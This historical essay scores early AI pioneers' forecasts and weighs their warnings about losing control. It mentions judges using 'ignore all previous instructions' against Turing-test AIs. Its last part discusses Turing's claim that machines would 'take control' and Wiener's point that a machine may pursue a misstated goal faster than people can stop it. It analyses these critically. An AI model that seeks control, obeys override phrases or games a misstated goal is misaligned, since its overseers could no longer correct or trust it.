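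The largest study is by Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026), in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*. They ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges on six tasks, including conversation, captioning pictures and estimating colours. They found that the gap between people and AI is narrowing.

Wellyanto and colleagues tried the harder task of having a machine imitate a particular person to people who knew that person. They built a system that drew on ten years of one researcher's private messages. In ten rounds, judges chose between the system and a friend who was also pretending to be the researcher, and they picked the system seven times. When the real researcher played against the system, judges picked the researcher in 13 of 20 rounds. With so few rounds, both results could easily be luck. Ten coin tosses split 7–3 or more unevenly about a third of the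 time.

Judges made small talk in 61 per cent of the five-minute games in San Diego, and asked the kinds of questions Turing had imagined, about knowledge and reasoning, in only 12 per cent. Jones and Bergen suggest that the test now measures how humanlike a machine seems more than how intelligent it is. This is a good reason not to treat a pass as proof of human-level AI, but it doesn't change how Turing's forecast scores, because he was predicting results in the game.

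### "At least 100 years"

Turing gave two other dates on the radio, and they are hard to reconcile. In May 1951 he said it was probable that by the end of the century a machine could answer questions so well that it would be "extremely difficult to guess" whether the answers came from a man or a machine. That is a bolder forecast than the one in his 1950 paper, which allowed for judges being right 70 per cent of the time, because judges who are right that often do not find it extremely difficult to guess.

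Eight months later Turing took part in a BBC discussion with Max Newman, the philosopher Richard Braithwaite and the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson. The script survives as *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?* (1952). Turing describes a version of his test in which a jury questions a hidden machine or person. The jurors should not be experts on machines, and the machine passes if it fools a considerable proportion of them. Newman says it will be a long time before the machine stands any chance with no questions barred. Turing replies, "Oh yes, at least 100 years, I should say."

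Proudfoot uses this remark to argue that Turing's supposed prediction that a machine would pass his test by about 2000 is a myth. She is right that he didn't predict this in his 1950 forecast, but he came close to doing so in his 1951 talk. His two radio remarks are consistent only if he thought a machine could do well with some limits on the questions long before it could do so without them.

Taken literally, Turing's 1952 remark was too pessimistic, because a machine had a good chance with no questions barred by 2025, after 73 years. Jones and Bergen don't seem to have restricted what judges could ask. Some judges typed nonsense and some told their partner to ignore all previous instructions, and both were among the most effective strategies. The judges were ordinary people, as Turing wanted. But he set no time limit in the discussion and may have meant a much longer interrogation. Jones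 and Bergen say that tests of an hour or more might be more exacting.

In his 1950 paper, Turing also predicted that by the end of the century one would be able to speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". In 2026 people often speak this way, but they can still expect some philosophers to disagree. There's no good way to date the change without knowing how many people must stop objecting.

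### Four predictions for 1967

On 14 November 1957 Simon gave a talk at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. He spoke for himself and Allen Newell, with whom he had written some of the first AI programs. The talk came out the next year as Simon and Newell (1958), *Heuristic Problem Solving*. They made four predictions for the next ten years, without attaching probabilities. They said in the introduction, reproduced in the mailing-list post *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, that they were "willing to make" the predictions because of how fast research was progressing.

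Their first prediction was that a computer would be the world's chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition". According to AGIRecord, a website that collects failed AI predictions, the best chess programs of 1968 were still well below master level. The witness on the Chessprogramming wiki had read the articles on the program behind the prediction, and says he laughed because he knew too much about chess. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997, thirty years after the deadline. The match was not for the title, so Deep Blue never officially became champion, but the prediction made an exception for rules that keep computers out. The ratio of actual to predicted time is 40/10, or 4.

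They also predicted that a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. By 1962 computers were proving theorems. Good, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, admired a program's proof that if two sides of a triangle are equal, so are the angles opposite them. Call the equal sides OA and OB. The program compared triangle AOB with the same triangle read in the other order, BOA. The two match because OA = OB, OB = OA, and the angle at O is the same in both, so the angle at A must equal the angle at B. Good thought some computer proofs, including this one, were better than what the programmers would have come up with. But the theorem is in Euclid, and Pappus of Alexandria had found the same proof about sixteen centuries earlier.

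The next two candidates were new theorems, but it is debatable whether either fulfilled the prediction. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries match. The theorem was important, but they had devised the strategy, and the computer worked through a very long list of cases. In 1996 William McCune's program EQP proved the Robbins conjecture by itself, settling a question about the algebra of logic that had been open since the 1930s. Whether this theorem was important enough is a matter of taste, since some very good logicians had failed to prove it but it mattered little to most of mathematics. If it counts, the prediction came true 29 years late.

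In 2025 AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, found a way to multiply four-by-four tables of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than a well-known method from 1969. The prediction had clearly come true by November 2026, when an AI guided by a mathematician proved the Riemann hypothesis. A sceptic could have called the 2025 result clever calculation, but the proof is an important new theorem by any standard, even though Riemann stated the hypothesis himself. Counting to 2026, the prediction took 69 years instead of 10, a ratio of 6.9, which is the worst for any of the pioneers' predictions that have clearly come true.

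### Music and psychology

Simon and Newell set a less definite standard for music. They predicted that a computer would write music that critics would accept "as possessing considerable aesthetic value". They didn't say how many critics had to accept it, or whether the critics should know that a computer had written it. Knowing this could easily decide the result, because it may change how a critic listens.

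A string quartet composed with a computer, the *Illiac Suite*, already existed when Simon spoke, so he was predicting that computer music would get better. Forty years later, an audience at the University of Oregon heard a piece in the style of Bach by David Cope's program EMI and mostly took it for real Bach. But an audience's reaction doesn't show what critics would think, and much of the value of a good imitation of Bach comes from Bach. There is no obvious year when the prediction came true, but nothing suggests that it had by 1967.

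Good made a more cautious guess about the same thing. He wrote in 1962 that if machine intelligence had an upper limit, machines would still translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, but most of their work would seem "uninspired by gifted human standards". He set no date, so his guess can't go in the table, but he said much more than Simon and Newell did about what to listen for.

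Their fourth prediction was that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about what programs are like. Checking the word "most" would require counting psychological theories, and the second half of the prediction is so broad that it might cover any theory that describes the mind as processing information. Many psychologists did come to describe the mind that way.

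The prediction was also partly about the forecasters' own plans. According to the National Academy of Sciences memoir *Allen Newell* (2024), Newell worked steadily from the autumn of 1955 to understand the mind through computer simulation. He came to concentrate on the limitations that kept his early programs from growing into a general theory, and his last book on the subject appeared in 1990. His work shows that theories could take the form of programs and that a general one was far from finished by 1967, but it doesn't show what most psychologists were doing.

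### Good keeps guessing

Good made at least four dated forecasts in eleven years, and he stated his uncertainty more carefully than Simon did. In a 1959 report, which Muehlhauser quotes, he guessed that "a really useful artificial brain" would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which gives a range from about 1972 to 1989. The estimate was conditional on someone building one within a hundred years, which he thought "odds on", meaning more likely than not.

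Good expected that once a machine could design a better one, people would hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines and would no longer need to work. That hasn't happened, so his forecast is still open after 67 years, though someone might say that language models are really useful artificial brains and that the machine therefore arrived in the early 2020s. To stretch his guess of 20 years to 67, one has to multiply it by 1½ three times (20 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 67.5), so his margin of error, though honest, was much too narrow.

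In 1962 he wrote that someone would first have to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Going from there to a baby would cost many times as much, but going from an ordinary baby to a baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more. People could then educate the machine and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Science would develop far faster than it ever had, and human scientists "might have to take a back seat". He guessed that "all this will come to pass" in 1978, at a cost of about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten.

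He introduced the guess with "For what it is worth" and warned that his expectations might be wrong. By late 2026 AI was solving famous problems in mathematics at a rate that fits part of his description, but he was writing about all the sciences. If we count mathematics alone, the ratio is 64/16, or 4. Otherwise the forecast is still open, so the ratio can't be lower than 4.

Good's 1965 forecast is the best known, because it accompanied his argument for an intelligence explosion. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", and thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build one in the twentieth century. Nobody did, but if "more probable than not" meant 55 per cent, his penalty is 0.55², or 0.30, which is only slightly worse than the penalty for claiming no knowledge. People who quote the forecast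 as a blunder usually leave out how little confidence he expressed.

By 1970 he expected the ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take ten years, a range that ended in 2004. That estimate was twenty-four years away, whereas in 1962 he had put the explosion only sixteen years away. These aren't quite the same milestone, but he seems to have noticed how slowly things were going.

### Minsky's generation

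Minsky's 1961 statement that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence" hardly counts as a forecast. The word "may" commits him to very little, and some of the people he was addressing could have outlived him by many years. He was 33 at the time, and machines had not surpassed us in general intelligence when he died in 2016.

In 1967 Marvin Minsky was much more definite. He wrote that he was convinced that within a generation "few compartments of intellect" would remain beyond machines and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved." If a generation is thirty years, the deadline was 1997. Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess that year, but no computer could hold a sensible conversation or reliably describe a photograph, so the forecast failed.

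It is harder to say whether the forecast has come true since. He wrote "few compartments", not "none", and a machine might enter a compartment without doing everything in it as well as people. In late 2026 machines write essays and software, translate, diagnose, compose and prove theorems, and it takes some effort to name a compartment of intellect they haven't entered. On that reading, one could say the forecast came true in the mid-2020s, but a reader who thinks "substantially solved" implies human-level AI should leave the question open. Either way, the ratio so far is about 2, and he gets a larger penalty for "I am convinced" than Good got for his careful phrasing.

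### Two quotations that need correcting

Simon wrote in 1960 that in twenty years machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do", but he expected that people would still have many jobs because of comparative advantage. People usually quote only the first claim, as a prediction that machines would make human workers unnecessary by 1980. Muehlhauser quotes the whole passage.

Comparative advantage is an idea from economics, and it applies even if machines are better at everything. Suppose that in one day a machine can process 500 invoices or dig 5 trenches, while a person can process 20 invoices or dig 1 trench. The machine gives up 100 invoices for each trench it digs, while the person gives up only 20, so more invoices get processed if the person digs the trenches. Simon thought people would keep their greatest comparative advantage in work that involved handling rough surroundings,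 such as operating earth-moving equipment, and in some problem solving and face-to-face services.

Muehlhauser concludes that it isn't clear that Simon was predicting human-level AI. That may be too generous. As the example shows, people can keep a comparative advantage in digging even when machines dig better, so Simon could expect people to keep some jobs without withdrawing his claim about what machines would be able to do. That claim was about what was "technologically" possible, and he discussed jobs separately, as a matter of economics. The passage shows that he wasn't predicting mass unemployment, but he was still badly wrong about technology. His list of the jobs that people would keep has proved much more accurate than the famous sentence.

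The other quotation may not be genuine. In November 1970, *Life* magazine published an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a robot at Stanford. Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" was three to eight years away. According to the quotation, the machine would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and tell a joke, and a few months later it would be a genius.

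Minsky denied saying this as soon as he saw it in print, and wrote a long rebuttal. Many years later he told an interviewer that Darrach had made it up. Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article, said that many of the direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. He also said that Darrach described watching Shakey hurry from office to office, although the team had never demonstrated anything for him because they were changing computers at the time. Muehlhauser lists other errors. Darrach misspelled the robot's name, called Turing "Ronald", and suggested that the robot might explore the moon for months on its own, when it could barely get down a straight corridor.

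Minsky had a reason to deny the remark, and Muehlhauser could not find a copy of the rebuttal. Minsky also recalled sharing McCarthy's view at the time, that an intelligent system might take anywhere from four to four hundred years. The earliest evidence Muehlhauser found of Minsky quoting that view is from 1981, so Minsky may have remembered his younger self as more cautious than he was. His 1967 forecast wasn't cautious, but it allowed a whole generation, which is hard to reconcile with a 1970 claim that the machine might be only three years away. We shouldn't score a forecast based on a report from so careless a witness when we have Minsky's own published forecast.

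### The scores

The ratio of actual wait to predicted wait favors people who predict a long wait. Turing's 1950 forecast came true 25 years late and Simon and Newell's chess forecast 30 years late, a difference of only five years. But their ratios are 1.5 and 4, because Turing had allowed fifty years and Simon and Newell had allowed ten. Turing deserves some credit for correctly expecting the problem to take decades, but the ratios don't mean that he was nearly three times as good at picking dates.

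The rows aren't independent either, since Good's four forecasts are successive guesses about closely related events and shouldn't count as four separate failures. Each ratio marked "at least" will keep rising until the predicted event happens.

| Claim | Made | Promised | Met or still open | Actual wait ÷ predicted wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing: judges right no more than 70% of the time after five minutes | 1950 | About 2000 | 2025 | 1.5 |
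| Turing: "extremely difficult to guess" whether man or machine | 1951 | About 2000 | 2025, in short conversations | 1.5 |
| Turing: a machine stands a chance with no questions barred | 1952 | 2052 or later | 2025, read literally | 0.7 or less |
| Simon and Newell: world chess champion | 1957 | 1967 | 1997 | 4.0 |
| Simon and Newell: important new theorem | 1957 | 1967 | 2026 (1996 if the Robbins conjecture counts) | 6.9 (3.9) |
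| Simon and Newell: music that critics value | 1957 | 1967 | No agreed standard | No score |
| Simon and Newell: most psychological theories as programs | 1957 | 1967 | No agreed standard | No score |
| Good: really useful artificial brain | 1959 | About 1979 | Open | At least 3.3 |
| Simon: machines capable of any work a man can do | 1960 | 1980 | Open | At least 3.3 |
| Minsky: machines "may surpass us" | 1961 | "Our lifetime" | Too vague | No score |
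| Good: explosive development in science | 1962 | 1978 | Open | At least 4.0 |
| Good: ultraintelligent machine, "more probable than not" | 1965 | By 2000 | Open | At least 1.7 |
| Minsky: few compartments of intellect left | 1967 | About 1997 | Mid-2020s on a loose reading, otherwise open | About 2 |
| Good: ultraintelligent machine | 1970 | 1994, give or take 10 years | Open | At least 2.3 |

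## Did they foresee how machine intelligence would be built?

The pioneers also made claims about method, and some of these have proved more accurate than the dates they predicted. The leading AI systems of 2026 are neural networks, which consist of many simple units joined by connections of different strengths. A training program, rather than a person, sets these strengths by adjusting them over an enormous number of examples until the network gives good answers. Several pioneers can be counted as forerunners of this approach, but by the late 1960s the best-known leaders of the field were trying to build intelligence in another way.

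### Turing's child machine

Turing arrived at the idea of a learning machine by working out how long it would take to program an adult mind by hand. He thought a machine could play the imitation game well with about 10⁹ binary digits of storage, at least against a blind man, since most of the brain's memory probably held visual impressions. He could write about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working for fifty years might finish the job, he wrote, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". His arithmetic is right if they worked every day of the year (60 × 1,000 × 365 × 50 is about 1.1 × 10⁹). Turing concluded that a faster method was desirable.

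Turing's faster method was to write a program that simulated a child's mind and then educate it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, so that the starting program could be short. The first attempt would probably be poor, so the experimenter would teach it, see how well it learned, change the design and try again. Turing compared this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He expected his method to be faster than evolution because an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a way to fix it, while evolution depends on random mutations.

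Some of the teaching would use rewards and punishments. A punishment would make the machine less likely to repeat what it had just done, and a reward would make it more likely to. Turing had taught one such machine a few things, though he admitted that his method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. He also saw that rewards and punishments convey very little information. The amount that reaches a pupil taught only this way can't exceed the number of rewards and punishments given. A child who had to discover the words of the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for each wrong guess, would end up "very sore indeed". The teacher would therefore also have to instruct the machine through some kind of language.

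The same arithmetic helps explain why developers now train language models first to predict the next word of existing text. A yes-or-no signal carries at most one binary digit of information, but finding out which of 50,000 possible words came next can carry nearly 16. Developers use rewards mainly afterwards, on a network that has already learned a great deal. Turing didn't suggest predicting text, but he understood why training with rewards alone would be far too slow.

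Turing was much less definite about what to put inside the child machine. It could be as simple as possible, or it could have a complete system of logic built in, with definitions and propositions taking up most of its memory. If the second kind of machine stored as facts that its teacher had said "Do your homework now" and that everything the teacher said was true, it would deduce the order and start work. Turing also didn't know whether to begin with something abstract, such as chess, or to buy the machine the best available sense organs and teach it English, and he thought people should try both.

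Turing wrote that the teacher of a learning machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", a point that later divided the field. He also wanted his definition of a machine to include one that engineers had got working by experiment, even if they couldn't satisfactorily describe how it worked.

### Machines modelled on brains

Good suspected in 1962 that clever programming might not be enough to make a machine intelligent. The machine might also need networks that looked random, with many parts working at the same time, as in a brain. People would train it like a baby, first by demonstration and then by talking to it, with rewards and punishments throughout. He thought combining such a network with an ordinary computer "might well be the solution".

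Good based his plan to start with a small lizard on the history of evolution. A baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, and our ancestors spent only about a million of those years in human form. He inferred that most of the difficulty was in reaching the lizard, and that the rest was largely a matter of expense. This anticipates part of Moravec's paradox, since it treats an animal's ordinary abilities as the hard part. But the networks that now prove theorems didn't need a lizard's abilities first, because they learned from text that human adults had written and could skip most of the route that evolution took.

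In a footnote, Good passed on a warning from a correspondent, R. A. Fairthorne, that experiments on artificial neural nets may be very misleading if the nets are too small. Fairthorne compared this to the scale effect in engineering, where a small model can behave differently from the full-sized version. His warning is arguably the most accurate remark in Good's article.

In *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, von Neumann had already estimated that the central nervous system has about 10¹⁰ neurons, while the machines of the time had between a thousand and a million comparable parts. Nobody had experience with systems as complex as a brain. He also asked how anyone could build a reliable machine from unreliable parts. Shannon (1958) explained that the brain made this question interesting because single neurons seem unreliable, yet the brain keeps working remarkably well even after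 injury. In *The Computer and the Brain*, von Neumann estimated that the nervous system calculates to only two or three decimal figures, while computers of his day used ten or twelve.

Today's neural networks look rather like the brain as von Neumann described it. They have billions of adjustable connections, which developers often store to only two or three significant figures, and they tolerate faults. Liu (2024), in *Notes for a talk on the history of neural networks*, quotes the engineer Bernard Widrow on MADALINE I, a machine his team finished the night before a meeting in the early 1960s. It performed some very complex pattern discriminations the next day, and the team later discovered that about a quarter of its circuitry was defective. Von Neumann deserves credit for a good description more than for a forecast, because he was explaining how brains differ from computers and did not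 predict that engineers would get intelligence by copying the differences.

Shannon came closer to a forecast. In the 1961 panel discussion that Muehlhauser quotes, he suggested that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a computer whose parts had no function that anyone could describe separately. In an ordinary computer, by contrast, an engineer can point to a component and explain that it holds a digit or adds two numbers. Two years later, Shannon cautioned that simulating neurons would probably produce few spectacular results within a decade or two.

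### Intelligence as search

Newell, Simon and McCarthy took a different approach. IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* summarises its founding idea, which was that people can represent knowledge as a set of rules and a program can use logic to work with them. Newell and Simon argued that a system with enough such facts and premises would eventually develop broad intelligence. Their approach is now called symbolic AI, because the programs work on symbols that stand for things a person could name.

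Newell and Simon's first program, the Logic Theorist, treated a proof as a path through a tree whose branches were the steps that the rules of logic allowed. The tree was far too large to explore completely, so the program used rules of thumb to drop branches that looked unpromising. It found proofs of some theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead's work on logic, and at least one was shorter and more elegant than theirs.

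Their next program, the General Problem Solver, compared the current state of a problem with the goal and searched for an action that would reduce the difference. Given 3x + 2 = 11 and asked for x, a program of this kind would detect the extra 2 and subtract it from both sides, leaving 3x = 9, then detect the 3 and divide both sides by it. If the program couldn't apply an action immediately, it first worked on the smaller problem of making that action possible.

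The approach could handle more than textbook exercises. Burck (1964), in the Fortune article *Will the computer outwit man?*, describes how Geoffrey Clarkson studied the way a trust investment officer chose securities and wrote the steps into a program. Burck reports that in several tests the program predicted the officer's choices very accurately, down to the number of shares. He wrote that intelligence could be simulated either by modelling the nervous system or by analysing problems and programming their solution. He called the second method more productive, adding "so far" in brackets.

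Burck also reported the opinion of Arthur Samuel, whose checkers program was the most famous learning machine of the time. Samuel thought that teaching a machine to be intelligent required a higher order of understanding than the machine itself would have. He put the chance of building a reasonable copy of the brain at about the same as the chance that every American would have a coronary on the same night. Burck added other people's estimate that a copy would cost over a quintillion dollars (10¹⁸), at five cents a cell and one cent a connection. That estimate must be wrong, because at those prices Burck's own figures of ten billion cells and an average of a hundred connections each give about $10.5 billion, roughly a hundred million times less.

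### Programming or hardware?

Turing believed the problem was mainly one of programming. He expected engineering to improve enough, and thought the machines probably would not need to be any faster. McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues also wrote in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* that the main obstacle was people's inability to write good enough programs. The people who tried to build neural networks found that both the machines and the programs were obstacles.

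The programming obstacle was how to train a network with more than one layer. In the early networks, each unit multiplied its inputs by the strengths of their connections, added up the results, and switched on if the total passed a threshold. When a single-layer network gave a wrong answer, researchers could easily see which connections to change. With two layers, nobody could tell which units in the first layer had caused the error. Nils Nilsson, who worked on the problem at the Stanford Research Institute, later recalled that this "stymied us all".

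The solution, called backpropagation, uses calculus to measure how much each connection contributes to the error. The training program then changes every connection a little:

new strength = old strength − step size × (change in error ÷ change in strength)

For a connection in an early layer, the program finds the last term by multiplying the effects along each path from that connection to the output, then adding up the products. The units have to respond smoothly for this to work. If they were plain on-off switches, a tiny change in a connection would usually leave a switch where it was, so the effect, and any product that includes it, would be zero.

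Paul Werbos worked out the method in the early 1970s and asked Minsky to support his thesis. As Werbos remembered it, Minsky refused, saying that everybody knew neurons sent out ones and zeros, and that nobody would believe two non-biologists who said otherwise. The mistaken idea that neurons are simple switches, which had been so useful to von Neumann in 1945, was now hindering the method that made neural networks work.

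Hardware was at least as serious an obstacle. Minsky built a network with 40 neurons, then abandoned the approach because he decided that it was either a bad idea or would need thousands or millions of neurons, and he couldn't afford to build such a machine (quoted in Liu, 2024, *A Scrapbook of Neural Network Lores*). The computer scientist Peter Norvig tried a network as a student in the early 1980s, after hearing a talk by Geoffrey Hinton. It managed two easy tasks but ran for two days on the first real problem without settling on an answer, so he and his friends went back to writing rules. Norvig thinks the biggest change since then has been computing power, ahead of better data and better methods.

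Turing reasoned that computers were fast enough because their parts worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. But all the cells of a brain can work at once. By von Neumann's figures, a machine with a million parts, each a thousand times faster than a neuron, could perform at most 10⁶ × 10³ = 10⁹ operations in the time the brain's 10¹⁰ neurons took to perform one each. That is a tenth of the brain's rate, and a machine with a thousand parts would reach only a ten-thousandth of it. The comparison is crude, but anyone could have made it in the 1950s, and it suggests that Turing's margin of safety did not exist.

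### How the two programmes compare with 2026

*A Sociological History of the Neural Network Controversy* (Olazaran, 1993) reports that researchers had almost abandoned neural networks by the later 1960s, and that the argument over them did not reopen for nearly twenty years. According to another history column in Communications of the ACM, the methods that dominated AI from the 1960s to the 1980s owed nothing to statistics or probability, whereas most present systems model the statistics of large collections of data. The founders of symbolic AI didn't predict this shift to statistical methods.

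| Question | Turing and Good | Newell, Simon and McCarthy | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the machine's knowledge come from? | Mostly from teaching | Mostly from facts and rules that people write | Mostly from training |
| Must its builders understand how it thinks? | Turing: no | McCarthy: yes, and Samuel agreed | No |
| How does it solve a hard problem? | Largely left open | By searching among possible steps | Trained networks, often combined with search |
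| What makes its reasoning valid? | Turing: perhaps built-in logic | Explicit rules of logic | Nothing guarantees it, unless a separate program checks the steps |

The symbolic programme was right about some important things that the other side had left vague, including that hard problems involve search. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, searched through possible moves and used neural networks to select which ones to consider. Samuel's checkers program had combined search with learning in a similar way in the 1950s, so the two approaches were never as separate as their supporters made them sound.

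Mathematics shows the combination best. Levent Alpöge found his proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, a trained network, and Lean checked every step by fixed rules. The founders of symbolic AI would have recognised a program like Lean, but they expected people to write the rules of thumb for choosing steps, which a network now learns.

Turing had described this division of labour in 1950. At each stage of a proof, the rules of logic allow a very large number of steps. Choosing well among them makes "the difference between a brilliant and a footling reasoner", while the rules keep the reasoning sound. He thought a teacher might supply some of the advice on how to choose, and the machine might work out the rest from experience. This describes a modern theorem-proving system better than anything he wrote about rewards and punishments, though people quote it much less.

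### When does a correct guess deserve credit?

A pioneer could have guessed the right method by luck, so a correct guess is stronger evidence of insight if it was specific. A likelihood ratio measures the strength of that evidence. It is the chance that someone with insight would guess correctly, divided by the chance that someone without it would. Someone without insight who chooses between two equally plausible methods will be right half the time, so the ratio can be at most 1/0.5, or 2. With ten equally plausible methods, it can be as high as 10.

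A correct prediction is also stronger evidence of foresight if experts disputed it at the time. When 90 per cent of a field expects something, anyone who repeats the common opinion has a 90 per cent chance of being right, and even someone with perfect foresight is only about 1.1 times as likely to be right. The evidence is also stronger if the prediction was right for the reasons given, because a guesser would have to get the reasons right by luck too.

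Turing wanted to teach the machine because writing everything by hand would take too long, and that is largely why rule-based systems lost out to ones that learn. Oregon State University's *A Brief History of AI* explains that rule-based systems couldn't grow or adapt to new situations, and took too much labour to build and maintain. Turing's argument is even stronger now, because the largest LLaMa network that Jones and Bergen tested takes up about 6.5 trillion binary digits. At a thousand digits a day, one person would need nearly 18 million years to write it.

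The claim was less original than it looks today. Good and Rosenblatt both expected machines to learn, and Minsky counted learning among the five main problems of the field. A Dr. Gill also expected it, and said, according to Time's *Machines with Experience*, that complex skills such as surgery could not be built into a machine from the outset. The guess for which Turing probably deserves most credit is that people could build an intelligent machine without first understanding intelligence. McCarthy and Samuel later took the opposite view, but developers in 2026 still can't explain in detail how their networks reach most of their answers.

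Turing deserves no credit for foreseeing neural networks, at least based on the 1950 paper, which leaves the machine's design open. He expected teaching it to take about as much work as teaching a child, but a large language model trains on thousands of times as much text as a person could read in a lifetime. He was also wrong about speed. In the same paper he called the statistical evidence for telepathy "overwhelming" and proposed putting the players in a "telepathy-proof room", which counts against the suggestion in Antikythera's edition of Agüera y Arcas's book that he might have been right about everything.

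Shannon's 1961 suggestion was fairly specific. He named two tasks and said only that they may need a machine with an unusual property. Neural networks now do both tasks, and it is often impossible to say what one of their units does on its own, because the same unit may take part in several unrelated jobs. Shannon was right about the property, but he expected to find it in the computer itself. The networks run on digital chips whose every part has a known function, and only the trained connections are hard to interpret.

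Shannon's caution in 1963 would deserve little credit alone, because most predictions that nothing spectacular will happen soon are right, but it is more impressive together with his earlier remark. Enthusiasts for neural networks expected quick results, and critics expected the approach to fail. Shannon thought that something like it might be necessary and that it would take a long time, which is roughly what happened. Networks began to revive only in the mid-1980s, with about ten thousand connections, and the one that Jones and Bergen tested has about forty million times as many.

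A reader in 1975 would have judged the pioneers' foresight differently. In its first ten years, the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, went to eleven people, according to Communications of the ACM. Four of them were Minsky, McCarthy, Newell and Simon, who by then all favoured symbolic methods. Rosenblatt was dead and his perceptrons were out of fashion. A writer asking that year who had predicted correctly would have chosen the four prize-winners, and could have claimed Turing's support by quoting his passage about a machine that deduces that it has to do its homework.

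## Do the pioneers' warnings support present warnings about losing control?

Turing, Wiener and Good all wrote that intelligent machines might escape human control, and people who warn about this today often quote them. Their warnings are claims about the consequences of intelligent machines, on which a computer designer has no special authority. But each man also gave a different reason for his warning, and anyone can examine those reasons.

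### Turing on the radio

Turing raised the subject in two radio talks in about 1951. One was for *The '51 Society*, a BBC discussion programme made in Manchester. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing (1951) argued against the claim that "You cannot make a machine to think for you". He asked his listeners to assume, for the sake of argument, that intelligent machines were possible, and considered the consequences. He expected machines to "outstrip our feeble powers" soon after they began to think. They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control," he said, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*.

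Turing's argument is only a few sentences long, and its weak point is the step from cleverness to control. He gave reasons to expect machines to become cleverer than people, but cleverness doesn't automatically bring control. The cleverest people in a country, for example, seldom run it. A machine would also need an aim that control would serve and a means of getting control, and Turing mentioned neither.

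Turing was more guarded in his other talk, in the series with Hartree and Newman. He thought that even if people could keep the machines subservient, perhaps by turning off the power at strategic moments, "we should, as a species, feel greatly ...". He pointed out that pigs or rats could in theory overtake us too, but nobody worries about this because it would take millions of years. He thought the danger from machines was much closer and, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within the next thousand years, which made it "remote but not astronomically remote".

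The AI researcher Yorick Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes the passage without these qualifications. The middle is missing, with no sign of a cut, so the sentence about feeling humbled leads straight to "This new danger is certainly something which can give us anxiety". Without Turing's comparison with pigs and rats and his timescale of a thousand years, the danger sounds much nearer than he said it was.

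### Was Turing joking?

Diane Proudfoot, in IEEE Spectrum's *Mocking AI Panic*, credits Turing with anticipating many of today's worries, but she reads his remarks about a takeover as partly mocking. A blog post from Oxford University Press (2018) similarly argues that he made fun of both enthusiasts and alarmists. He teased the enthusiasts by telling the newspapers that a machine's sonnet "will be better appreciated by another machine", and the alarmists by describing machines that never die and sharpen their wits by talking to each other.

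Gonçalves (2023), in *Irony with a Point*, agrees that Turing was being ironic but thinks he meant what he said. He finds the same argument in Turing's writings every year from 1947 to 1951, so it was more than a joke for the radio. He thinks Turing was satirising intellectuals who might give up independent thought to keep their power. One likely target was the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who had complained in 1949 that comparing thought to the workings of machines encouraged "political dogmas inimical to man's happiness". Turing hoped machines would one day do the work of such intellectuals and turn them into ordinary citizens.

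The talk supports both readings. Turing was clearly teasing when he said that intellectuals were probably wrong to fear for their jobs, because they would have plenty to do trying to understand what the machines were saying. But he derived the machines' takeover from the assumption he had asked his listeners to make, and he gave no sign of rejecting that conclusion.

Neither Proudfoot's nor Gonçalves's reading of Turing gives much support for citing him as a prophet of doom. Proudfoot thinks Turing was making fun of people who panicked. Gonçalves thinks Turing was serious but hopeful, and that he believed learning machines would help spread power through society if individuals, rather than large corporations or states, educated them. Turing expected machines to take control "at some stage", but there is little sign that he wanted anyone to prevent it.

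### Wiener on speed and purpose

Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) made a much fuller argument, and he certainly meant it as a warning. In his autobiography, quoted in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2017), he recalled deciding to move from "the greatest secrecy to a position of the greatest publicity" about the dangers of new technology.

Wiener's argument applies to any machine that pursues a badly stated goal faster than people can follow, even if the machine isn't cleverer than they are.

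He accepted that people might eventually be able to understand anything a machine did. But they might not manage it until long after the machine had finished. People can prevent an accident only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time until the damage is done

One of Wiener's examples was a car. At 30 metres per second, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels 45 metres before the brakes begin to work, so a driver who first sees a wall 40 metres ahead can't stop in time. He also compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who can't stand up because he can't sense his body's position. An off switch is similarly useless to an operator who doesn't know when to use it.

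The second half of the argument concerns badly stated goals. If the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity, unsaleable bottles may bankrupt him before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener's more alarming example was nuclear war. Programmers couldn't train a machine to fight one by giving it experience of real ones, so they would have to use war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points and destroy the country. Wiener therefore wanted people to be sure that they had given a machine "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

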